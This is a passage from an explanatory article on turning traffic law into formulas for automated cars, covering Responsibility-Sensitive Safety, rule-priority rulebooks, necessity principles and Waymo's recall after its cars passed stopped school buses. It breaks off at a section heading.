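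More than a third of the drivers didn't keep the required following distance, even though the formula sets a shorter gap than a human needs to be safe. It uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which few people can match, and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car, almost as hard as the car in front. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the required gap is only about 7 metres. The failure rates for the separate rules add up to about 65%, and about 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so hardly anyone broke two, and tailgaters and speeders were mostly different people.

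Drivers did better at junctions. Almost all gave way correctly at two recorded German junctions, and about 90% obeyed the stop-line rule. The 90% figure overstates compliance, because most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign. Drivers who broke the rule usually rolled through slowly, or stopped on or just past the line.

A car that obeyed all these formulas would therefore drive differently from most people around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect little disruption, since an automated car reacts faster than a person and can safely follow at a shorter distance. Faster reactions resolve the concern about gaps, but they don't help a car that keeps to the speed limit fit in with drivers who exceed it.

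### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Translating statutes leaves out a driver's most general obligation, the duty of care. Under the law of civil wrongs, this duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a mathematical interpretation of the duty called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, a driving-technology company that belonged to Intel.

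"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a formula because test driving could never supply enough evidence of safety. Human driving in the United States causes about one death per million hours. The paper assumes the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, and calculates that demonstrating this would take around 30 billion miles of driving. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

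No formula can promise that a car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can do nothing if they all close in. RSS aims instead to ensure that the car never *causes* a crash, and it builds on five common-sense principles:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid hitting the car in front.
2. Don't force your way into a gap that is too small.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone else fails to yield.
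4. Take extra care where you can't see well.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

The third means, for example, that a green light doesn't entitle a driver to hit a car stuck in the junction.

For each situation, RSS gives a safe distance and a "proper response", which is what the car must do once the distance is no longer safe. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that this is useful because it reduces the question of whether there will be a crash to a condition the car can check now.

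### A following distance, worked through

Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. The worst case that RSS allows for is that the front car brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

or zero, if the result is negative. Here

- *d* is the gap between the rear car's front bumper and the front car's rear bumper;
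- *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's speed;
- *ρ* (rho) is the response time, before the rear car starts to brake;
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- *b* is the least braking the rear car will then apply;
- *B* is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car doesn't stop instantly.

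If both cars are doing 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. That is close to the familiar two-second gap, which is 40 metres at this speed. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term shrinks to 38.5 and the distance falls to 24 metres.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
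|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more, not 4 | 24 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 48 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 68 m |
| Response takes 1.5 s, as an alert human's might | 83 m |

When the gap falls below *d*, the proper response begins. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe. The front car must not brake harder than *B*.

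The formula prevents a rear-end collision because it keeps the gap between the cars above zero both at the start and when both have stopped, and the gap must be smallest at one of those two points. This is because once the cars reach the same speed, the front car, which is braking harder, is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this proof to a whole drive by applying it to each dangerous episode in turn. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the result for cars in a single lane.

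A similar formula covers sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. Two cars side by side are always too close lengthways, so the situation becomes dangerous if they drift too close together, and the proper response is to stop drifting. The car calculates a response to each vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works only if the required responses don't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car could have to accelerate and brake at once.

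If every road user obeyed all the rules, there would be no collisions, and if two collide in full view of each other, at least one must have broken the rules. Under RSS, whoever broke them is responsible. Hasuo explains that this appeals to manufacturers, who currently can't tell how far their liability extends, because a car that followed the principles would not be to blame. That is also a reason for caution, since the company that wrote this definition of blame had a commercial interest in how blame was assigned.

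### From a company's formula to a standard

The IEEE, an international engineering body, began work on a standard using RSS as the starting point, with an Intel engineer as chair, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. The standard was to define a rules-based mathematical model of how automated vehicles make decisions.

IEEE standard 2846 (2022) is much more modest. It lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about what other road users might reasonably do, and it doesn't require anyone to use RSS. The working group's slides, IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), illustrate the idea with the question of whether a human driver would allow for a pedestrian beside the road jumping sideways into traffic at any moment, or would rely on experience of what pedestrians usually do.

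*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the assumptions concern only motion, and that the standard leaves their refinement to regulators or manufacturers. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard contains no procedure for testing whether a vehicle conforms and does not specify how the vehicle should behave. The standard also does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe with each other. RSS did guarantee this, but its proof worked only because it fixed everyone's responses as well as their assumptions. The standard had to drop the fixed responses so that different companies could accept it.

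IEEE has since published a guide to applying the standard and approved an amendment. Its working group has no further projects under way. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the method to obtain numerical limits on road users' movements from recorded traffic. Designers can use these limits to set up tests.

### What counts as reasonable?

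Many legal terms are deliberately vague. Maierhofer and colleagues suggest that traffic law avoids precision because courts have to decide cases on little evidence. They argue that this reason no longer applies with automated cars, which record what happens around them and can measure it.

Their junction rules put numbers on a German law that forbids a driver to enter a junction if it would endanger someone with right of way. The car endangers another driver if it makes that driver, less than 15 metres behind it, brake at 1 m/s² or more. It also does so if the other driver would reach the area where their paths cross within a second, or if the car enters that area less than half a second after the other has left. These thresholds are sensible, but unless somebody adds further terms, they are the same for a motorcycle on a dry road and a loaded lorry on ice. A judge can take the ice into account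 without having planned for it.

Engineers can look for better numbers in court decisions and drivers' behaviour. Manas and colleagues cite a German rule of thumb for a sufficient gap, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 36 metres at 72 km/h. They also describe a project that used hundreds of recorded lane changes to decide how far a car can stray sideways before it interferes with others, and another that allows 5% over the speed limit to match how police enforce it. Court decisions seem the safer guide. Drivers' usual behaviour is evidence of what other drivers will tolerate, but more than a third of the motorway drivers followed too closely, and a threshold fitted to their habits would permit the same.

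RSS has the same difficulty in a more general form. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that RSS tries to separate assertive driving from aggressive driving, a line that depends on what a particular society accepts. The junction paper objects more strongly that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from any country's law. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present it as only one interpretation of the duty of care, and acknowledge that the norms behind that duty change as courts decide cases. A formula can't replace the courts' judgement, but it can make the disagreement more precise. In the San Francisco case, applying RSS would mean checking whether the car, after accelerating for its response time and then braking, would still have stayed clear of everywhere the pedestrian might go. Koopman and Cruise could then have argued about the response time and the pedestrian's possible movements,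 which would be more productive than arguing about "as necessary".

### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

The motorway rules contain several exceptions that drivers apply without thinking. If another car cuts in and takes away the safe gap, the car behind has three seconds to restore it, so that it is not at fault for someone else's manoeuvre. A car must not go faster than traffic to its left, unless that traffic is in a queue and the car is only slightly faster, or a broad line separates them, or the car is on a slip road joining freely moving traffic. Each exception needs its own definitions. "Slightly faster" means by less than 20 km/h, and "congestion" means at least three vehicles ahead in the lane moving at 10 km/h or less.

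Software can handle exceptions that someone has anticipated. Manas and colleagues describe a system that stores a basic rule with layers of exceptions that override it, such as permission to cross a solid line to get round a stalled vehicle. When the car uses an exception, the system can record that the manoeuvre broke the basic rule but was allowed. A rulebook is another way to handle conflicts between rules.

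The junction rules leave out police officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists, buses and level crossings, all of which a driver is most likely to meet at junctions. Starting without them was reasonable, and the researchers planned to add pedestrians and cyclists. But in 2025, Manas and colleagues still described encoding even one country's full traffic code as daunting.

RSS needs fewer exceptions because its principles are so general, but it still has gaps. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The following car has traffic on both sides, so it can't swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. It isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. The driver who swerved behaved badly but wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept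 that this crash may have no clear culprit.

### Who chooses the numbers?

At 72 km/h, the formula of Maierhofer and colleagues requires a gap of about 7 metres, while the RSS example requires 43. Both formulas use the same physics, and each comes with a proof or a legal citation. Most of the difference comes from their assumptions about braking, and the rest from the response time and from allowing for the rear car to speed up before it brakes. With another set of values that Hasuo quotes for RSS, the required gap is 34 metres.

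Choosing between those distances means deciding how much risk to accept. A short gap saves road space and discourages others from cutting in, but if the front car brakes harder than expected, people in both cars could be hurt. In the worked example, if the front car braked at 10 m/s², the gap would be 5 metres too short in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the front car could stop instantly would make the model safer, but would not allow normal traffic flow.

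Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car may assume that a pedestrian waiting at a red signal will stay on the pavement, so it can drive past at normal speed. If the person steps out while there is still room to stop, the car must brake, but it is not responsible for hitting them when there is too little room. RSS also permits an assumption about how fast a child might emerge from behind a parked car. A careful driver who saw a seven-year-old at the kerb would slow down regardless of who would be to blame. A manufacturer can add that caution, but the proof that the car won't be to blame for a collision holds without it.

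The best defence of the formulas is that they make these judgements open to inspection. A human driver also estimates how hard the car in front might brake, but nobody can inspect that estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values for this reason, which is a good answer if regulators do so. In the documentation for Intel's open-source RSS software, *Parameter Discussion* describes the values as not yet defined and supplies initial ones that users can change. IEEE's guide describes ways to find suitable values. Anyone who reads the settings can therefore see the judgement, but in practice an engineer may still make it.

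### Correct formulas, wrong inputs

All these proofs assume that the vehicles' true positions and speeds are known. If the car in the worked example measured the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it was really 20, it would calculate a safe distance of 38 metres and follow 5 metres too closely, even though the proof would still be valid. IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the scope of standard 2846.

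Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle perception separately. They want at least two independent sensing systems to be able to detect every object, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. Redundant sensing is a reasonable answer to missed objects, as long as the systems don't fail for the same reason, but it helps less when the sensors work and the software misclassifies what they detect. At 2.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and an RSS check based on that classification would probably not have triggered a response.

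Traffic rules written as formulas depend just as much on perception. The stop-sign formula applies only if the software detects the sign, and the junction rules assume that the car has an unobstructed view. The tests on recorded traffic couldn't expose this weakness because drones filmed the traffic from above, where every vehicle at the junction is visible, including any that a parked van would hide from a driver waiting at the line.

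## What should the car do when its rules conflict?

Even if a car perceives everything correctly and every rule has a sound formula, sometimes no trajectory obeys all the rules. Suppose a delivery van stops in a narrow street with a solid centre line, and the car behind can't get past without crossing the line or scraping the van. If the planner treats both rules as hard constraints, it rejects every path past the van, and the car waits until the van leaves.

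A car can also get stuck with nothing in front of it if it never nudges forward at a four-way stop. Manas and colleagues point out that it might wait there forever, because human drivers expect some assertiveness, even though creeping out too early is sometimes a violation. In 2018 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, asked for views on whether automated cars should sometimes break rules by mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit or edging through pedestrians. According to MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), the Commission's paper favoured a speeding margin similar to the one police tolerate, generally 10% plus 2 mph, which would allow 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

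A priority order covers more cases than a list of written exceptions, because it determines which rule the planner breaks whenever it can't follow them all.

### Scoring violations and ranking rules

nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the automotive supplier Aptiv, used a priority order in its cars. Censi and colleagues describe the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They rule out no trajectory in advance, since sometimes every available outcome is bad and the car must still choose one. Each rule is a formula that gives a trajectory a violation score, which is zero if the trajectory complies and rises with the seriousness of the breach.

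The way violations are scored determines what the car does once it has to break a rule. If a 45 km/h limit is scored as pass or fail, a car that has already exceeded it can't improve its score by slowing down. If the score is the number of seconds spent above the limit, the planner can reduce it by slowing the car as soon as possible. If the score also grows with the excess speed, the planner can reduce it further by keeping the excess small. For collisions with people, the researchers suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows as much as possible.

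The rulebook then ranks the rules. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. When the rules form a single list from top to bottom, the better trajectory is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where the two differ, regardless of the rules below it. This is called a lexicographic order, and it works like alphabetical order.

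A rulebook can also leave some pairs of rules unranked, which makes it a partial order. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four paths for a car approaching an obstacle:

- *a* stays blocked behind the obstacle;
- *b* squeezes past inside the lane;
- *c* crosses the lane boundary to leave more room;
- *d* does the same by a longer route.

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. Clearance and lane keeping come in between and aren't ranked against each other. Under this rulebook, *b*, *c* and *d* all beat *a*, and *c* beats *d*. Neither *b* nor *c* beats the other, because *b* does worse on clearance and *c* does worse on lane keeping.

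The researchers consider such gaps useful because an authority could fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. Developers can fill the gaps by ranking an unranked pair, merging rules of equal rank into one weighted score, or adding a new rule at the bottom. They prove that none of these steps reverses a preference already in the rulebook, though adding a rule anywhere else might. A company could therefore start from an international rulebook and refine it for each country.

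In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks contained about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that they would need about 200, arranged in about a dozen priority groups, to cover all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### The slow cyclist in numbers

When a car is behind a slow cyclist, its choice can depend heavily on the order of its rules. Suppose the oncoming lane is empty and the car has three options, with the invented figures below. The weighted cost is 10 points per metre of lost clearance, plus 20 per metre over the line and 0.5 per second of delay.

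| Option | Clearance lost | Distance over the line | Delay | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 0 | 0 | 30 s | 15 |
| Squeeze past in lane | 0.7 m | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Cross the solid line | 0 | 1 m | 0 | 20 |

A planner that minimises the sum squeezes past the cyclist. These weights treat a metre of the cyclist's clearance as equal to 20 seconds of the passenger's time. The engineers may never have intended that trade-off, since it appears in the software only as the ratio of two weights.

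Suppose the planner applies its rules in a strict order: keep enough clearance, don't cross the line, make progress. The first rule eliminates squeezing past and the second eliminates crossing the line, so the car waits. If the engineers swap the last two rules, the progress rule eliminates waiting, and the car crosses the line.

Three rules can be ranked in six ways, and each of the car's three options wins under two of those rankings. Each option does badly on exactly one rule, so the car sacrifices whichever rule the engineers ranked last. It waits if progress is ranked last, crosses the line if the line is last, and squeezes past the cyclist if clearance is last. The road, sensors and physics are the same in each case, so the ranking is a moral choice about whether the passenger's time, the authority of traffic law or the cyclist's safety should give way.

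### Applying the order in real time

Minimum-violation planning uses a strict order of rules to choose a trajectory. The planner finds the smallest achievable violation of the top rule, discards every trajectory that does worse, and repeats this with the next rule down. Manas and colleagues describe a version that sorts all the rules into classes and ranks every class against every other. nuTonomy's planner searched a graph of possible paths, which suits this method. A strict order is slower for a planner that adjusts its path continuously, which has to solve several optimisation problems in a row every time it replans.

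Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck. Their controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulations, comfort and efficiency. Ten times a second, it plans the next three seconds by solving a single optimisation problem. It multiplies the square of each tier's violation by a weight of 100 million for safety, 100,000 for regulations, 100 for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

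The researchers stress that such weights favour the higher tiers without guaranteeing their priority. Squaring a small number makes it much smaller, so slight violations carry little penalty even in the top tier. Intruding 1 centimetre into the safety margin at the road's edge carries a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.01², or 10,000, while exceeding the speed limit by 1 m/s carries one of 100,000. The controller would give up as much as 3 centimetres of that margin to avoid speeding by 1 m/s. A strict order would forbid this trade, though it seems sensible.

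The team tested the controller in simulation on 150 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, each lasting about 19 seconds. It typically found a plan in 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds, far too long for a moving car. They then stopped each search after about 90 milliseconds and used the best plan found, which cut the longest time to 104 milliseconds.

On 16 safety and traffic rules, the controller's compliance averaged 93.6%, against 93.7% for the recorded human drivers. Two simpler planners averaged 91.8% and 91.5%. To test whether the tiers mattered, the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight. The shortfall against the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points, and it was 1.03 points when every tier had the highest weight. Ranking the tiers therefore helped more than weighting every tier heavily, although the gain was less than one point.

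The controller did worse than the human drivers on some of the rules included in the average. It kept within the speed limit 97.3% of the time, against 99.5% for the humans, and strayed more often onto surfaces that cars shouldn't drive on. It made up for this partly by keeping better following distances. It scored 98.9% for leaving enough distance when passing cyclists, against 99.3% for the humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores are inflated because moments with no cyclist nearby count as compliant. The controller also had no specific terms for stop signs or for yielding at crosswalks, and the simulator supplied the true position of every road user, which no real perception system can do.

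The controller's most useful feature may be its log of how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle. The controller relaxed the collision margin in 2.5% of time steps and its planned route in about 17%. After an incident, an investigator could look up which rule the car had relaxed and by how much, which is much harder with a single total penalty.

### Is a strict order too strict?

Under a strict order, no loss lower down the list, however large, can outweigh one higher up. The car that waits 30 seconds behind the cyclist would also wait 30 minutes, and it would accept any delay for one extra centimetre of clearance. A weighted sum can avoid this. If the penalty for lost clearance rises from 10 to 30 points per metre, squeezing past scores 21 penalty points and crossing the line still scores 20. The car then waits if the delay will be under 40 seconds and crosses the line if it will be longer,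 which is closer to what a sensible driver would do.

Designers can soften a rulebook in several ways. Censi and colleagues score clearance only when it falls below a threshold, so extra centimetres stop mattering once there is enough room. Designers can also give two rules equal rank and weigh them against each other. This brings back weights, but only between things that someone has agreed to trade off. Or they can add a rule against delays of more than 20 seconds and rank it just above the rule against crossing the line. Waiting 30 seconds then breaks the new rule by 10 seconds, so the car crosses. Under the earlier rulebook it would have waited, so the designers would have to check what else the new rule had changed.

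Priorities also seem to depend on context. Crossing a solid line on a straight, empty road is nearly harmless, but doing it just before the brow of a hill could kill someone. No single ranking of keeping to one's side of the line against making progress can be right for both cases. Designers can keep the ranking fixed and change how heavily each violation is scored. A British rulebook could give a crossing a score of zero when the Highway Code's exception for passing slow cyclists applies, and a higher score as the view ahead gets shorter. But designers have to anticipate each context, and the car has to measure how far ahead it can see.

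A strict order seems right for the most important rules but too crude for the others. The car should never put a person at serious risk to save time. A strict order guarantees this however long the delay, whereas a weighted sum guarantees it only within the range of situations its designers checked. But people do trade comfort against punctuality, or stray a few centimetres out of their lane to avoid a long queue, and the software should probably make such trades too.

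### Replanning when the car neglects someone

The supervisor that Suryana and colleagues added to their simulated car lets the effective priorities change during a drive. It applies meaningful human control, a philosophical idea that requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects.

Separate formulas set the ratings for the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker. The driver's rating stays at 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, then falls by about 18% with each further second. The cyclist's rating falls when the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further once the car has been that close for 5 seconds. The policymaker's rating falls as the car moves over the line. The researchers based the distances and times on studies of cyclists and drivers.

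In the simulation, the car put the law first until the driver's rating dropped below the threshold of 0.7, then overtook the cyclist. If it had ranked clearance, line and progress in a strict, fixed order, it would have stayed behind. The ratings also help explain the car's behaviour, because anyone reviewing the drive can see whose rating triggered the change.

The supervisor detects neglect, but Suryana and colleagues leave open how a planner should choose between trajectories that neglect different people. Their formula for the cyclist shows the difficulty. The rating drops below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, so on a road 7 metres wide every overtake briefly fails the cyclist, even one that leaves as much room as possible.

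In a companion paper, the same team added a "balance function" to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. It reduces the scores when the weights are unequal, and makes them zero if anyone's weight is zero. But it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number, so for any set of nonzero weights, it can't change which trajectory wins. It works as a warning about lopsided weights, but someone still has to choose them.

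It is also questionable whether a driver's impatience should count as a reason to break the law. The cyclist's relief from being followed was only a side effect of the illegal overtake.

### When may a car break a traffic rule?

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) give a much narrower answer in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. The group, which included the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and collaborators at Ford, asked whether Ford's corporate policy of always following the law should apply to automated driving. They argue that American law already contains a priority order, because courts and juries look beyond the traffic code to the duty of care and the defence of necessity.

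Their order puts the duty of care to every road user first, avoiding harm second and the traffic code third. The car may set aside a specific traffic rule only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe.
2. The car can't avoid the collision while obeying the rules.
3. The software predicts that obeying would cause greater harm.
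4. The manoeuvre doesn't breach the duty of care to anyone else.

The conditions resemble the necessity defence. In Florida, for example, the defence requires that the defendant faced a real and imminent danger, had no reasonable alternative and avoided more harm than they caused. In a 1987 case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court held that drivers may, when prudent, leave their lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane.

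Defendants who intentionally created the emergency can't use Florida's necessity defence. D'Amato and colleagues sensibly leave this condition out of the car's instructions. A car that has caused a dangerous situation should still avoid hurting anyone, even if its maker can't use the defence afterwards.

Outside emergencies, the principles require the car to obey every explicit rule. Gerdes says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that a car has no legal basis for speeding just because the humans around it do. This requirement conflicts with the Law Commission's suggested tolerance, unless legislators write the tolerance into law. D'Amato and colleagues also defend obedience on democratic grounds. If automated cars follow the code, legislators can change how the cars drive by changing the code, which gives them more control over these cars than they have over human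 drivers. A developer who thinks a rule holds up traffic without improving safety should raise it with the regulator.

When a rule's wording calls for judgement, the car may choose whatever keeps traffic moving without unreasonable risk. For instance, if the local code allows drivers to cross the centre line to avoid an "obstruction", the software may treat a double-parked vehicle as one, which would free the car stuck behind the delivery van.

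The slow cyclist is a harder case. The car can brake, so no collision is imminent and the necessity principle doesn't permit it to cross the line. It has to wait unless the law makes an exception, as the British rule does, or "obstruction" can reasonably include a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h. The delay falls mainly on the car's occupants and the drivers behind, who can ask for the rule to be changed. Some people will find this too rigid, but the alternative is for a company to decide privately how much delay justifies breaking the law.

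### Who should set the order?

Censi and colleagues want national or global rules on safety and liability, following public debate, rather than leaving the most important priorities to engineers. They would let each manufacturer make the remaining choices. Aptiv similarly argued that companies should share a set of ranked principles while their cars' driving styles differ.

One of nuTonomy's simulations shows why the matter shouldn't be left to a company. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car was going too fast to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake before hitting something. When the rulebook put avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle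 coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. There may be good reasons to stay in the lane, such as sparing a driver who has done nothing wrong. But a manufacturer also saves money when someone else is to blame, and the ranking would be the same whichever reason was behind it.

D'Amato and colleagues believe that existing law makes new legislation unnecessary. This is persuasive for emergencies, since courts have considered similar cases for decades, but less so for everyday conflicts. Few minor traffic violations reach an appeal court, and a state court's ruling binds only that state. A judge or jury also assesses a necessity defence after the event, whereas an engineer has to put numbers on "imminent" and "greater harm" before the car is driven. If an authority published even a short list of priorities, with its reasons, engineers would have firmer guidance and the public could object to it.

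Any ranking of the rules still depends on perception. Before a car crosses a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, its software has to establish that the vehicle is parked, not waiting in a queue, and that the oncoming lane is empty. Someone must decide how certain the software has to be, and the required certainty should differ for a plastic bag and a person lying in the road. Few people would dispute the priority of the rule at issue in Waymo's recall over stopped school buses, but ranking a rule highly doesn't help if the software never applies it.

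## Why did driverless cars pass stopped school buses and enter closed roads?

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side. When a bus stops to load or unload children, other drivers generally must stop and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds away. This rule is much more specific than "reasonable care", yet Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly from September 2025.

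An incident in Atlanta, Georgia, on 22 September prompted the first federal investigation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car approaching the right-hand side of a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then steered right around the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove down the road past its left side. It passed near children who were getting off, as well as the stop arm and the crossing arm, a bar that makes children walk far enough in front of the bus for the driver to see them. When NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

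### Two norms and a changed prediction

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect to the regulator. The software had one norm about staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out, and another about not holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses as well as school buses. The second norm is sensible in itself, since a driverless car that blocks a bus trying to pull out delays everyone on board.

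The two norms didn't cause this behaviour until Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, in a release dated 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

Most human drivers would see the mistake at once. A bus with its stop arm out is staying where it is, so a waiting car can't be holding it up. The stop arm should have triggered the first norm and ruled out the second for that bus, but the software evidently didn't use the stop arm that way.

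The bad prediction would have been harmless if the software had ranked staying stopped for the bus above moving out of the way. It apparently did the reverse, because Waymo's new software no longer gives moving priority over staying stopped. The old ranking was probably in place before August, but it caused no known trouble while the predictions seldom brought the two rules into conflict, so ordinary test driving was unlikely to expose it. Engineers might have spotted the problem in a written ranking of the rules, although a system with large learned components may not have one.

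Changing the priority was a better fix than restoring the old prediction method, because it works even when a prediction is wrong. But it doesn't settle every case. If an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, the car has good reason both to move aside and to stay stopped. Waymo wrote that the car would not put moving aside above "appropriately remaining stationary", and the word "appropriately" allows exceptions that the recall report doesn't list.

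Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. In October its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and all 3,067 affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December and attributed 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. The citations were all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

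### Why the school district counted more

The school district in Austin, Texas, kept its own count of incidents in which Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses. On 24 November 2025, Topka, who heads the NHTSA office that investigates defects, asked Waymo about a letter in which the district cited 19 incidents (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (Campus Safety Magazine, 2026) put the district's count at 20, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that it had reached 24 by 20 January. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more incidents.

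These figures are compatible with Waymo's 12 because they measure something different. Waymo counted citations, in any city, that it had traced to one software fault. The district counted every illegal pass of its buses during the school year, whatever the cause and whether or not it led to a citation.

In one of the Austin incidents, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which did not reach every car until 17 November.

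The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the usual school bus pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient. There was a case for refusing, since some passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. But the district was asking for a pause of only a few hours on school days, while Waymo found out whether its fixes worked. The company tested its software around the district's buses in December, and on 14 January the district said that the violations were continuing.

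### A wrong answer from a person

The most recent violation had happened two days earlier. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The road has two lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

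An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. Nobody crashed, and humans were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

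The car stopped when it should have and sent the agent the right question. The new priority had no effect after the agent replied "No", because it applies only to buses with active signals and the software accepted that there were none. The NTSB has not yet said why the agent gave that answer. The agent might have had a poor view, used a badly designed screen or been careless, and each problem would need a different remedy.

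An agent who wrongly answers "Yes" delays an empty car by a minute or so, but one who wrongly answers "No" sends it past children who may be about to cross. Designers could therefore let a single agent confirm that a bus is loading, but require stronger evidence before the car drives on. For example, a second agent could check the video, or the car could wait until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded away.

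Nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the car or its remote staff used to decide that it could proceed despite a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 3 December 2025). It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to calculate how often the cars respond wrongly.

### Did the recall work?

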